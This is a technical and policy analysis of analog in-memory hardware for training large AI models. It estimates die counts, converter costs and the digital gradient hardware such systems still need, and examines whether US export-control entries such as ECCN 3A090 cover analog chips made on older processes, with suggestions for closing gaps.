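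Wu and colleagues' test in which 8-bit gradients ruined a digital model's training may overstate the problem. The smallest positive number in their 8-bit format is about 0.002. The loss is an average over 16,384 tokens, so the error signals at the model's output are at most about 0.00006. These would all round to zero unless they were first multiplied by a scale factor, which the test's description doesn't mention. Developers routinely use such factors when they train digital models in 8 bits. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the matrix arithmetic in training its 671-billion-weight V3 model, although it kept the running totals in higher precision.

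A second test, by Wu and colleagues, is more convincing because they scaled the numbers first. They added the 16,384 contributions to individual gradients one at a time, rounding the running total after each addition. With 8-bit totals, the error grew quickly as more of the contributions cancelled out. Even 16-bit totals had considerable errors where cancellation was strongest. This matters for training inside the array because the cell holds the running total, and few cells come close to 16-bit precision.

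They also split a batch of 128 examples into smaller groups and wrote to the simulated cells after each group. The smaller the groups, the further the final update was from the correct one, even though these cells had no imbalance between upward and downward steps. Adding up the whole batch digitally and writing once avoids most of this error.

### What five model sizes can support

The five models are good evidence that mixed-precision training does not suddenly break down between 7 million and 124 million weights, provided the cells behave like the simulated ECRAM. They are much weaker evidence of the exact rate of improvement. Wu and colleagues ran each model once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. The two exponents differ by only 0.007, and a 2.3% change in the largest analog model's loss would erase or double that difference. Model size, data and compute also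 grew together, so the fits cannot separate their effects.

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model's loss stays above zero. The fits leave out this floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at about 1.69 for their own data. If extended, Wu and colleagues' digital fit would cross that value at roughly 2 billion weights, so the real curve must flatten before then. Wu and colleagues extend their curves only tenfold and describe them as a guide to choosing the next model size.

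Whether analog training is useful at the frontier could depend on how the analog gap changes as the curve flattens. If analog hardware makes a model perform like a digital one three quarters its size, the gap in loss will shrink as models grow, and a developer can compensate with a somewhat larger model. If noise instead adds a fixed amount to the loss, scaling becomes much less attractive. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, an extra 0.1 of loss for a model with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would be roughly as bad as cutting the compute by a factor of 60. The gap in the table above is about 0.3. Results from five small models are not enough to show which possibility is right.

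### The distance to frontier models

Developers often keep the size of frontier models secret, but GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, about 1,400 times as many as the 123.6 million in Wu and colleagues' largest model. Training that model took about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, not counting the hardware simulation. One H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations a second could do the equivalent digital training in about 75 minutes. A training run with a trillion weights and ten trillion tokens would need 33 million times as many operations.

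Commercial analog chips are also far from this scale. TetraMem, a US start-up, finished designing its MLX300 in October 2026. The chip holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights and is meant for running audio, vision and small language models, according to *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026). Storing a trillion weights would take more than 15,000 of these chips. The MLX300 also uses a 12 nm process, which is newer than mature nodes.

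The record for simulated training partly reflects what academic groups can afford. Training a billion-weight model on 20 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 83 hours on one H100. Even if simulating the analog hardware made this thirty times slower, the run would take about 2,500 GPU-hours and cost several thousand dollars. Such a run would be a cheap way to test whether the gap shrinks, and running it with ReRAM settings would reveal more about ordinary foundries than another ECRAM result.

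### Engineering problems and a possible limit

Several of the remaining obstacles look like engineering problems. Wu and colleagues' simulation put each matrix on a single array, including one with 50,257 outputs. With the 4,096-line limit that Gokmen and Vlasov estimated, a real chip would need to split that matrix across 13 arrays and combine their partial results in the backward pass. Wider layers also make converters less accurate, but Wu and colleagues proved that, for common kinds of signal, the rounding error at the digital-to-analog converter grows only with a power of the logarithm of the width. High-resolution converters take up chip area and use energy, which the simulation did not count.

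These results provide little evidence about wear, because training the largest model took only 5,028 updates. The molecular cells described earlier can endure $10^{12}$ writes, so they would largely solve the problem of wear if a foundry could make them reliably.

Adding up gradients in analog may be a more basic limit, because the total must be very precise when contributions nearly cancel. If the errors are random, averaging reduces them only with the square root of the number of readings, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many readings. A digital adder needs only one more bit. Better cells could ease this limit, but analog training of large models will probably still keep its running totals in digital memory. That would limit how much work the analog arrays can take over, but it would not prevent mixed-precision training from scaling.

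Researchers disagree about how close analog training is to being practical. *An Emerging NVM-Based On-Chip Training Architecture with Non-Ideality Mitigation* (2026) calls its design "a practical solution" after simulating a classifier with 11.2 million weights. Wu and colleagues claim only that the faults they modelled do not inherently prevent scaling. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, calls broad use of analog training "an open problem". It suggests either combining analog and digital hardware or using analog chips for inference and fine-tuning and conventional accelerators for full pretraining.

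The optimists have the better case for mixed-precision training with excellent cells, where the simulated gap is fairly small and the remaining errors have known causes. But the sceptics are more convincing about the cells that foundries sell today and about training done entirely inside the array. Neither side has a physical experiment larger than the one from 2018.

### Fine-tuning and small models

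Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model, so it needs fewer and smaller changes to the weights. In the largest simulation of analog fine-tuning on Wu and colleagues' list, a vision model with 26.6 million weights was first trained digitally, then learned to distinguish only two or five new kinds of image. A similar experiment on physical hardware used 16 weights. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) presents a way to adapt pretrained language models to analog chips without retraining the whole model.

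Fine-tuning on analog chips matters little for controls on chip factories, because fine-tuning takes so little compute that gaming cards can already do much of it. It also requires a starting model, and so far those models have come from large digital clusters.

Reinforcement learning could be an exception. A model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, and developers now spend a lot of compute on this. Generating the attempts requires only the forward pass, which analog inference chips do best. A developer could keep the main weights fixed in analog arrays and train only a small set of extra digital weights, so the analog cells wouldn't need rewriting. This is speculative, but it would let analog chips contribute to training long before they could train a large model from scratch.

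Training small models from scratch is less of a concern for now, because analog chips would compete with cheap digital hardware that is already widely available. Falling compute requirements could slowly change this. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, near the middle of the range Barnett collects, today's $6 \times 10^{25}$-operation run would take $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations in three years. That is still about 33,000 times the largest analog training run anyone has simulated.

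## How much digital hardware an analog training system still needs

For $N$ weights and $D$ tokens, the six operations per weight for every token split into three equal parts:

$$6ND = \underbrace{2ND}_{\text{forward pass}} + \underbrace{2ND}_{\text{backward pass}} + \underbrace{2ND}_{\text{weight gradients}}$$

The mixed-precision method of Nandakumar and colleagues leaves the last part, the gradient work, to digital processors. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* that this limits the overall speed-up. Because the gradient work remains digital however fast or efficient the crossbars are, analog arrays can cut the digital matrix arithmetic by at most a factor of three.

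This would shorten the trillion-weight run described earlier from about three months to about one, but only for a developer who already has 20,000 H100s.

The factor is smaller in practice, because a Transformer also does matrix arithmetic that involves no stored weights. Its attention layers compare each token with the ones before it, using matrices that differ for every text. Wu and colleagues leave this work to digital processors. A Transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights and does $24d^2$ operations per token with them in the forward pass. For texts of $T$ tokens, attention adds about $2Td$ operations per token, which is $T/(12d)$ of that amount.

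A trillion-weight model could have 128 layers of width 25,600. With texts of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 3% to the arithmetic and the factor falls to 2.85. With texts of 131,072 tokens, it adds 43% and the factor falls to 1.9. The optimizer adds very little. It does perhaps a dozen operations per weight per batch, while the gradients take 20 million per weight in a batch of ten million tokens.

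### A trillion weights on 800 dies

The analog part of such a system could be small. Suppose each die is 500 mm², memory arrays fill half of it, each cell takes up 0.1 µm², and each weight uses two cells. A trillion weights would then need 200,000 mm² of cells, or 800 dies. If every die worked, they would fit on about eight standard 300 mm wafers.

The layers can work as a pipeline, with each layer processing a different token at the same time. If every array finishes one token's forward and backward products every 200 nanoseconds, training on ten trillion tokens takes two million seconds, or about 23 days.

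In those 23 days, the digital processors must do $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the gradients, or $10^{19}$ a second. This takes 10,000 processors running at $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of an H100. At a more realistic $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, it takes 25,000 H100s. An all-digital system would need 75,000 to finish in the same time. Eight wafers of analog chips would therefore replace 50,000 H100s, but the developer would still need the other 25,000.

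Published designs give quite different figures for the arrays. Gokmen and Vlasov's design stacks each pair of 4,096 × 4,096 arrays in the chip's wiring layers and allows 80 nanoseconds per multiplication. Each pair would cover 2.68 mm². *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (Marinella, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) describes a core with 1,024 × 1,024 weights, designed using data for a commercial 14/16 nm process. The core covers 75,000 µm² with 8-bit inputs and outputs, or 46,000 µm² with 4-bit ones. The table applies these figures to the same training run, with tiles or cores covering half of each 500 mm² die.

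| Assumptions | Dies | Time per token | Length of run | Gradient processors at full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 800 | 200 ns | 23 days | 10,000 |
| Gokmen and Vlasov | 640 | 160 ns | 19 days | 12,500 |
| Marinella and colleagues, 8-bit | 290 | 768 ns | 89 days | 2,600 |
| Marinella and colleagues, 4-bit | 180 | 48 ns | 6 days | 42,000 |

The gradients take about 230,000 processor-days in every row, apart from rounding differences. Slower arrays let a developer use fewer processors for longer, but no improvement in the arrays changes the total.

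The die counts are optimistic for cells that foundries sell today. Marinella and colleagues assume a cell with a conductance of 0.01 µS, while the cells in the NeuRRAM chip went up to 40 µS. Cells with such high conductance need smaller arrays, each with its own converters. For a classical 128 × 128 crossbar, *Enabling Energy-Efficient Deployment of Large Language Models on Memristor Crossbar* (2024) attributes 51% of the area to DACs, 45% to ADCs and about 2% to memory cells. If cells covered 2% of each die instead of half, the 800 dies would become 20,000, or about 180 wafers, which is still a tiny order for a mature foundry.

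Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. If a trillion-weight model used a twentieth of its weights for each token, computing the gradients would take 500 processors instead of 10,000. The arrays would still have to hold every weight, so the system would still need 800 analog dies, most of them idle at any moment. An all-digital system would also need only a twentieth of the processors, so the same 800 analog dies would replace fewer of them.

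The gradient processors don't have to be H100s. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip, could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second and kept its running totals in 32 bits. If 8-bit inputs and errors proved precise enough, about 109,000 chips of that speed could compute the gradients, while about 326,000 could do the whole run without analog arrays. For a developer limited to old production lines, analog arrays would reduce the number of digital chips needed by the same factor of three.

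### What the converters cost

In the 8-bit core that Marinella and colleagues designed, multiplying a vector by the whole matrix takes 12.8 nanojoules. The analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) use 9.4 nanojoules of that, and the memory cells use only 0.36. Reducing the inputs and outputs to 4 bits cuts the ADCs' energy by a factor of 16, partly because this kind of ADC counts through its levels one at a time.

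Area is also a problem. Gokmen and Vlasov calculated that giving each of an array's 4,096 columns its own ADC would take 104 mm², almost forty times the area of the array. Sharing each ADC among 64 columns reduces the total to 1.64 mm², but each ADC must then take about 800 million samples a second. Better circuits also reduce the area. In *CADC* (2025), a design for running trained image classifiers, the ADCs take up 14.9% of the computing block's area, compared with 57% in an earlier design of the same type.

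According to the review *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026), each extra bit of precision in an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) roughly quadruples the power needed once noise sets the limit. The review also notes that distinguishing every possible output of 256 rows of 5-bit cells would take 13 bits. At that rate, going from 9 bits to 13 would multiply the power by 256, so designers accept some rounding. They can also vary the precision within a network. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) chooses the ADC resolution for different parts according to how much rounding there affects the final loss.

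Wu and colleagues' language-model simulations use 16-bit digital-to-analog converters (DACs), which could be very slow. The core that Marinella and colleagues designed encodes each input as the length of a pulse, so every extra bit doubles the time. An 8-bit input takes up to 128 nanoseconds, but a 16-bit one would take up to 33 microseconds. At that speed, training on ten trillion tokens would take 21 years. A different kind of DAC would avoid this, and training may not need 16 bits. But the best accuracy results and the best speed estimates come from incompatible designs, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified any advantage in hardware efficiency.

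The converters' energy use matters less for the whole system than it might seem from these figures. With the 8-bit core, all the forward and backward products in the trillion-weight run would take about 70 megawatt-hours. Computing the gradients on 10,000 H100s at full utilization would take about 6,900 megawatt-hours. Even if the analog arrays used ten times as much energy as Marinella and colleagues estimate, they would use only about 10% as much as the gradient computation.

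### Memory and links between chips

With AdamW, the system stores three numbers for every weight. At four bytes each, these take 12 terabytes for a trillion weights, and the gradient totals for the current batch take another 4 terabytes. The total of 16 terabytes is roughly the memory of 200 H100s, so a system with 10,000 of them has plenty of room.

Memory bandwidth looks like a bigger obstacle, and Rasch and colleagues warn that computing gradients digitally requires a lot of it. But they assume batches of 100 inputs, and memory traffic per token falls as more tokens share each update of the gradient totals. Suppose one processor handles a block of 10,000 × 10,000 weights, and reads and writes 800 megabytes each time it updates its totals. If it updates them once every 13,000 tokens or so, it needs 300 gigabytes a second, about what a server processor gets from ordinary memory. A purpose-built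 gradient processor might therefore not need export-controlled HBM.

The links between the analog arrays and that same processor may be harder to provide. For every token, the processor needs 10,000 inputs and 10,000 errors from the arrays. At two bytes per value and 200 nanoseconds per token, that is 200 gigabytes per second, four times the capacity of a 400-gigabit-per-second network port. H100s within one server can exchange data faster than this, but ordinary links between servers are too slow.

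Each of the 800 analog dies would have to send out about 650 gigabytes a second, which would take nearly 190 of the 28-gigabit-per-second links that some 28 nm chips have used. The system must also store each layer's inputs until the matching errors arrive in the backward pass, which can't start until the whole text has gone through the forward pass. For one text of 8,192 tokens, the stored inputs take up about 380 gigabytes. Slower arrays would reduce the bandwidth needed but lengthen the training run.

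Data movement is a problem even in much smaller systems. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) reports that buffers and interconnects account for most of the time and energy when its design runs a small image classifier. Gokmen and Vlasov estimated that each of their tiles needs about 90 gigabytes a second. Fifty tiles working together would need 4.5 terabytes a second, more than the little over 3 terabytes a second carried by the fast on-chip bus they used as a reference.

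### Updating the weights inside the arrays

A system that computed and applied the gradients inside the arrays would avoid the factor-of-three limit. Rasch and colleagues compared digital and in-array gradient computation for a matrix of 512 × 512 weights, with a digital processor doing 175 billion operations a second. Computing the gradient digitally takes 3,024.5 nanoseconds per input, while their in-array method, AGAD, takes 62.1. Since the forward and backward products take only about 40 nanoseconds each, the digital version spends 97% of its time on gradients. Cutting the gradient time to 80 nanoseconds would require nearly forty times as much digital computing power.

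AGAD still needs digital memory to hold three one-byte numbers per weight, or three terabytes for the trillion-weight model. With arrays of 512 × 512, each of the 800 dies would move about 38 terabytes a second to and from this memory, more than ten times what an H100 gets from HBM. Static memory (SRAM) on the chip itself would be fast enough but enormous. In the 14/16 nm process that Marinella and colleagues used, one byte of SRAM per weight takes ten times the area of the analog core, and three bytes per weight would fill about 4,400 dies. Wider arrays that the chip reads less often could cut the traffic to about one terabyte a second per die, which would probably still require HBM.

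The multi-tile method of Li and colleagues avoids most of this memory. On two small image classifiers, they estimate that it needs 44 to 339 times less digital storage than mixed precision. But it uses three to eight analog tiles per weight matrix, which would raise the die count from 800 to between 2,400 and 6,400.

The main objection to in-array training is its accuracy. Marinella and colleagues measured a tantalum-oxide ReRAM cell and simulated in-array training with it. The simulated network recognised about 77% of handwritten digits, or 85% with better pulses, compared with 98% for digital training. Newer methods do much better. With cells of only 20 steps, AGAD matched or beat digital training on three networks of 77,000 to 235,000 weights, and it held up in a brief test on a vision model with 4.3 million weights. PANTHER, the largest in-array simulation on Wu and colleagues' list,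 trained 34 million weights by spreading each weight's bits over several cells, but it assumed a write accuracy that nobody has shown with realistic noise. No in-array method has come close to training a large language model.

Endurance is the other requirement. Rasch and colleagues counted the pulses in a small digit-recognition run. The busiest cells in the array that collects gradients each received between 0.5 and 4 pulses per example. If language training used a similar number per token, each of those cells would receive 5 to 40 trillion pulses over ten trillion tokens. The cells that hold the main weights received about ten thousand times fewer pulses in the small run, but over ten trillion tokens each would still receive 2 to 4 billion.

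Marinella and colleagues estimate a similar requirement of about 40 trillion pulses for a year of continuous training. They cite tantalum-oxide cells that survived a trillion full switching cycles, which they count as two trillion small changes. Rasch and colleagues, however, consider even "many millions of pulses" beyond current ReRAM. The trillion-cycle result came from cells operated as digital memory, so it is weak evidence of how long a cell can keep making small, even steps. For ReRAM from a foundry, Rasch's lower figure is safer to plan with.

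Building the gradient array from capacitors could solve the worst of the wear. The array only has to hold its values for about 100 to 1,000 examples, which at 200 nanoseconds each is at most 0.2 milliseconds. The leaky 10-femtofarad capacitor described earlier would lose only 0.02 volts in that time. Capacitors for a trillion weights would fill about 10,000 dies of 500 mm², which an ordinary foundry could make on fewer than a hundred wafers. The main weights would still need cells that last for billions of small pulses, and AGAD would still need its digital memory. But if someone solved those problems and made the method train large language models accurately, the need for thousands of H100s would largely disappear.

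### What the efficiency figures leave out

*Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* cites predictions that analog in-memory hardware could train networks 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently than GPUs. It also reports that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours. If the gradients are still computed digitally and use as much energy per operation as the rest of training did, even the best possible analog system would use about 430 megawatt-hours. A hundredfold improvement would lower the total to 13 megawatt-hours, which would require in-array updates or much more efficient digital processors.

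Marinella and colleagues do include in-array updates, and report that their analog core uses 430 times less energy than a digital core with SRAM. Much of this advantage comes from the digital design they chose, which fetches every weight from memory again for each input. Real digital chips fetch a weight once and use it for many tokens. But the digital core's arithmetic alone takes 4,500 nanojoules per training step, against 28 for the entire analog core, so the analog core would use 160 times less energy even if the digital core's memory access used none. They caution that these gains apply to single operations and that someone would still have to design a full accelerator.

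They also expected digital chips to become ten times more efficient during the five to ten years needed to develop analog hardware. They therefore set a target of 10 femtojoules per operation, a hundred times better than the roughly one picojoule that digital chips needed in 2017. An H100 needs about 0.35 picojoules for an 8-bit operation at its peak speed, so the target's advantage has shrunk to about 35 times.

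Gokmen and Vlasov estimate that one analog tile would do 210 trillion operations a second per watt. Adding the digital processors and communication needed for a full chip lowered the estimated efficiency to 84 trillion in one design and 20 trillion in two others. These figures cover only a single chip, and the trillion-weight model would need about 600 of their largest chips.

Many of the highest efficiency figures are for a macro, a single computing block with its converters, running a trained model at very low precision. The macro in *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* does 1,023 trillion operations a second per watt with 1-bit inputs and outputs and 2-bit weights, but 8.4 trillion with 7-bit inputs and outputs and 4-bit weights. *CADC* reports 725 trillion for its macro, but its whole-system evaluation finds energy savings of only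 1.9 to 22.9 times over other in-memory designs. Rasch and colleagues say that a complete energy estimate for training would require a specific chip architecture, and they compare only the time the weight update takes.

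## Whether the rules reach an analog chip made on an older process

The first version of ECCN 3A090, the US export-control entry for advanced AI chips, had a clause that covered analog chips by name (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2022). The version that replaced it about thirteen months later, in November 2023, has no such clause and covers chips with "digital processing units". An analog chip may still fall under the entry, depending on how one reads that phrase. The reading matters most for chips made at mature nodes, where the foundry presumption does not apply and only a chip's performance can bring it under 3A090.

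### The analog clause of 2022

The 2022 entry scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), by the bit length of each operation. Analog signals have no bit length, so BIS used 8 for every "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" unit, however precise it was. A chip met the performance threshold if its digital units, its analog units or both together scored at least 4,800.

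The technical notes clearly covered in-memory computing. They listed units that use memristors (a general name for resistive cells such as ReRAM) and units with analog or multi-level non-volatile weights. They also listed photonic and spiking units.

BIS counted $2N-1$ operations each time a unit updated an output from $N$ inputs, with each adjustable weight counted as an input. An array of 512 × 512 weights might do one matrix-vector multiplication every 100 nanoseconds with 8-bit inputs. If each column is a unit, it has 1,024 inputs (512 voltages and 512 weights), so each output takes 2,047 operations. The array then performs about 10.5 trillion operations a second and scores 84. If each cell is a unit, it has two inputs (one voltage and one weight), so each output takes three operations and the array scores 63. It is unclear from the notes which count is right.

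To fall under the entry, a chip also needed links that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in and out, not counting traffic with volatile memory such as DRAM. In the trillion-weight system described earlier, each of the 800 analog dies sends out about 650 gigabytes a second, so the 2022 rule would have covered them. A chip that stores a whole small model and exchanges only questions and answers would have stayed well below the threshold. This requirement therefore separated large training systems from small inference chips fairly well, although a designer could have avoided it by using more dies with slower links.

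### The 2023 rewrite

Exporters complained that they could not calculate their scores. One pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry used the word inconsistently. Another worried that the count might include any kind of data processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) considered writing a practical guide, then decided to simplify the formula with the help of its technical advisory committee. The resulting measure, total processing performance (TPP), counts only multiply-accumulate operations.

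The new entry covers chips "having one or more digital processing units" that pass the TPP or density thresholds. BIS removed the analog clause, along with the definition that mentioned memristors, and did not explain why. Its account of the new entry and its replies to comments on the old one are about clearer calculations and stronger digital chips, and do not mention analog chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably removed the clause by accident, or at least without much thought. It called the new paragraphs an expansion of the control, which would be an odd way to describe dropping a whole class of chips. The drafting also has other inconsistencies. BIS told one commenter that the revised 3A090 kept the transfer-rate condition, but the new text has no such condition. The related entry for computers that contain controlled chips still defines computers to include "analog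 computers".

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the same phrase when it reissued the entry in February 2025. The phrase is still in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, in a version that includes the April 2026 change to the deadline for chip designers. That version predates the November 2026 rule, but the rule mainly changes who can clear a chip at the foundry and who can rent one, so it probably didn't change this definition.

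### Does analog arithmetic count?

Nearly every analog training chip has some digital circuits, if only to scale inputs and compute the functions between layers. If any of these circuits is a digital processing unit, the chip satisfies the opening words of the entry. The dispute is then about what to include in its TPP.

The case for including analog arithmetic rests mainly on the technical note, which sums TPP over "all processing units on the integrated circuit" and does not use the word "digital" there. The note counts operations of the form $D = A \times B + C$, which a crossbar performs. The eCFR text also still lists "in-memory processors" among the chips the entry covers.

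That list is some evidence of what BIS intended. *A Growing Yard*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses it as such evidence when discussing ordinary central processing units (CPUs). BIS left CPUs off the 3A090 list but put them on the list for a weaker anti-terrorism control. But *A Growing Yard* argues that the AI chip controls were covering CPUs anyway, so the list is a weaker guide than the performance thresholds.

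One argument that the rules don't reach analog chips comes from their history. In 2022 BIS wrote separate clauses for digital units, analog units, and chips that combined them. A year later it kept the digital clause and deleted the other two. Lawyers usually presume that a deletion like this changes the meaning. The current text still lists in-memory processors, but that doesn't prove it covers analog ones, because some in-memory processors are fully digital, with ordinary adders next to the memory cells. The TPP formula also needs a bit length, and the current text no longer has the rule that set it at 8 for analog units.

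The entry does not define "digital processing unit". The regulations put defined terms in quotation marks, and this phrase appears without them. A designer could also put the analog arrays and converters in one package and the digital processors in another. The seller of the analog package could then argue that it contains no digital processing unit.

The broader reading is probably right for a chip with substantial digital arithmetic, because it fits the words of the technical note and the purpose of the rule. It is less convincing for a package with little more than arrays, converters and a controller. Export violations can also be crimes, and American courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal rule in the defendant's favour.

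Exporters normally classify their own products, so a seller can choose the reading of the rules it prefers and accept the risk of being wrong. A cautious seller can ask BIS for a ruling. But the law requires the agency to keep most licensing information confidential, so a ruling for one company might not help others.

### A 28 nm chip put through the tests

If analog arithmetic counts, the TPP of the 512 × 512 array is

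$$2 \times \frac{512 \times 512}{100\ \text{ns}} \times 8\ \text{bits} = 2 \times 2.62 \times 8 \approx 42$$

where 2.62 is the number of multiply-accumulate operations in trillions per second. A chip with 115 such arrays reaches a TPP of about 4,820 and passes the threshold of 4,800.

Such a chip stores about 30 million weights. At 0.1 µm² per cell and two cells per weight, its memory cells cover 6 mm². Even if they filled only 2% of the die, the die would be about 300 mm², much smaller than an H100. The 500 mm² dies in the trillion-weight example hold 1.25 billion weights each. If they take 100 nanoseconds for each forward or backward product, each die has a TPP of about 200,000, almost thirteen times that of an H100. If the rules count only digital arithmetic, the same die's TPP might be close to zero.

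A chip made entirely from planar transistors has no area that counts in the performance density formula, so the formula would divide by zero. The more natural reading is that the density test cannot apply, which leaves only the 4,800 TPP threshold. One could also argue that the density is infinite, in which case any planar chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 would be covered, and 39 arrays would be enough to reach that.

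The result changes if the package also contains a modern digital die. Suppose a designer combines 60 analog arrays, which together have a TPP of about 2,500, with a 100 mm² FinFET die that does very little arithmetic. Only the FinFET die's area counts, so the density is about 25, more than four times the threshold. If analog arithmetic counts, the package is covered when sold for data centres, although the arrays alone would not be. The FinFET die would also trigger the foundry presumption.

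A designer could avoid this by using 28 nm for the digital work as well. To keep up with the 115 arrays in mixed-precision training, the gradient processors would need to do one multiply-accumulate operation for each weight in the arrays every 200 nanoseconds. At 16 bits, this is also a TPP of about 4,820. A digital 28 nm chip can't do nearly that much. Google's first TPU had a TPP of only 736, so the work would take about seven such chips, each far below the 3A090 thresholds. On the narrower reading, neither the analog chip nor the digital chips supporting it would be controlled AI chips.

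The table applies the main tests to the 115-array chip, assuming it uses only planar 28 nm transistors.

| Test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090 in 2022 | Score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | Score of about 7,200 or 9,600, so covered if the links are fast enough |
| 3A090.a now, TPP | 4,800 | About 4,820 if analog counts, otherwise much lower |
| 3A090.a now, density | TPP of 1,600 and density of 5.92 | No area to divide by |
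| Foundry presumption | 16/14 nm or below, or non-planar transistors | Does not apply |
| 3A991.p (2023 text) | 8 TOPS or links of 150 GB/s | About 600 TOPS, so covered |
| 3A001.a.14, data conversion | For 9-bit conversion, more than 1.3 billion samples/s | Normally not covered |
| 4A004.b, neural computers (2023 text) | Hardware that changes its own weights | Arguably covered |

### Other entries that might apply

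The anti-terrorism entry 3A991.p can cover a chip that has no digital processing unit. The 2023 text covers any chip that performs at least 8 trillion operations a second, which two of the arrays would reach, and lists in-memory processors among its examples. But on its own, the entry mainly restricts sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea, and normally does not require a licence for China.

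Analog chips also contain many data converters, which have long had their own controls because radar and electronic warfare use them. One entry covers chips that convert analog signals to digital ones and then store or process the results. For nine-bit converters, it applies above 1.3 billion samples a second. If each converter serves 64 columns and the array finishes in 100 nanoseconds, the converter takes 640 million samples a second, about half the limit. The limit applies to each converter separately, so a chip with thousands of them would still fall outside this entry. The exception is converters that take turns sampling the same signal, whose rates are added together, but an in-memory chip has little need for that arrangement.

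The export-control entry that best fits an analog training chip may be an obscure one for "neural computers". The Bureau of Industry and Security defines these by their hardware's ability to "modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between computing elements, based on previous data. A chip that changes its conductances during training comes close to this description. The entry has no speed threshold, mentions no process node and does not contain the word "digital". It also covers components specially designed for such computers, and it requires a licence for exports to China.

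The entry may not apply. A crossbar changes the weights of its connections but not their number, unless a conductance of nearly zero counts as removing one. In mixed-precision training, a separate processor calculates the changes, so it is unclear whether the chip itself has the required ability or only the whole system does. The entry also describes complete computers and their components, and a general-purpose memory array may not be "specially designed" for one. Still, a company selling an analog training chip to China under the narrow reading of 3A090 would also need a good argument that this entry doesn't apply. That argument would be much easier to make for an inference chip with fixed weights.

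One more entry affects foundries directly. It covers custom chips whose function the manufacturer does not know, if they have more than 1,500 terminals, operate above 3 gigahertz or use gates that switch in under 0.02 nanoseconds. Gates at 28 nm probably switch that fast, so a mature foundry that makes an unexplained design for a Chinese customer may already need a licence. But if the customer says the die is a vision processor for cameras, the function is no longer unknown, and the foundry has no general duty at 28 nm to check.

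### Rules that depend on the customer

The Entity List applies to chips of any performance, and for some listed companies it also covers foreign chips made with American tools. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended that coverage to 28 Chinese organisations, several connected to supercomputing. A similar rule covers Huawei, so if TSMC made a 28 nm analog chip for it, the disagreement about digital processing units would not matter.

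The end-use rules are less useful against an analog chip made on an older process. The control on supercomputers measures 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which analog arrays do not perform, although the digital part of a large training system could exceed the limit on its own. The control on advanced chip factories does not cover a factory that makes only planar chips. BIS also told a commenter in 2023 that it had not intended the 2022 rule to affect mature-node production in China.

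The direct product rule for advanced computing depends on how the chip is classified. If the 115-array chip falls under 3A090, US law can cover one made abroad with American tools and sent to China. If it does not, an unlisted Chinese company can generally order the chip from a foreign foundry without a US licence. A barred company could then use an unlisted one to get around the customer lists, as Huawei used Sophgo, and the node-based checks that BIS introduced afterwards would not apply.

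### Restoring the analog clause

BIS could close much of the legal gap by deleting the word "digital" from 3A090. It could do almost as much by publishing an FAQ answer stating that analog multiply-accumulate units count toward TPP. The FAQ answer would be faster, but a company could challenge it more easily than a change to the regulation.

Rating analog precision is the difficult part. The TPP formula uses the bit length of the longer input to a multiplication. In the example, the voltage has 8 bits and the conductance might have 4, so the bit length is 8. But many chips send an 8-bit input as eight separate one-bit pulses. If each pulse takes 12.5 nanoseconds, the full multiplication still takes 100 nanoseconds, but the formula counts each pulse as a separate operation. That gives eight times as many operations, each with a bit length of 4, because the conductance is now the longer input.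 The array's TPP rises from 42 to 168, although it can compute no more than before.

In-array training also complicates the TPP count. When overlapping pulses update a weight, they add the product of an input and an error to the existing value, which is also a multiply-accumulate operation. If each update takes 20 nanoseconds, as Gokmen and Vlasov estimate, and is counted as an 8-bit operation, the array would have a TPP of 210, and 23 arrays would pass the threshold. However, a train of ten random pulses is much less precise than an 8-bit multiplication. The multi-tile method could also inflate the score, because it spreads each weight over several arrays.

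The fixed multiplier of 8 avoided some of these arguments. A better clause might count one multiplication per logical weight for each complete input vector, however many pulses and cells the chip uses, and then multiply the total by 8. This would overrate coarse chips and underrate precise ones, but sellers could calculate it. BIS would also need to say whether weight updates count.

Such a clause would catch some fairly harmless products. An analog chip's peak speed depends mostly on how many weights it stores, because all its arrays can in principle work at once. If TetraMem's MLX300 inference chip could read all of its 64 million weights every 100 nanoseconds, its TPP with the fixed multiplier would be over 10,000, about two-thirds of an H100's, but it could not replace two-thirds of an H100 in a training cluster.

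An existing licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, would reduce the burden for chips that exceed the 4,800 threshold but are not designed or marketed for data centres. For China, the exporter notifies BIS before its first shipment under an order and waits 25 days to see whether BIS objects. That is tolerable for a company selling a million camera chips to one customer, but harder for a start-up sending small batches to fifty. BIS could exempt more of these chips by controlling only those that store a minimum amount of weights, or by reviving the transfer-rate condition for analog units alone. The transfer-rate condition would exempt most small inference chips because they don't need the fast links that large training systems do.

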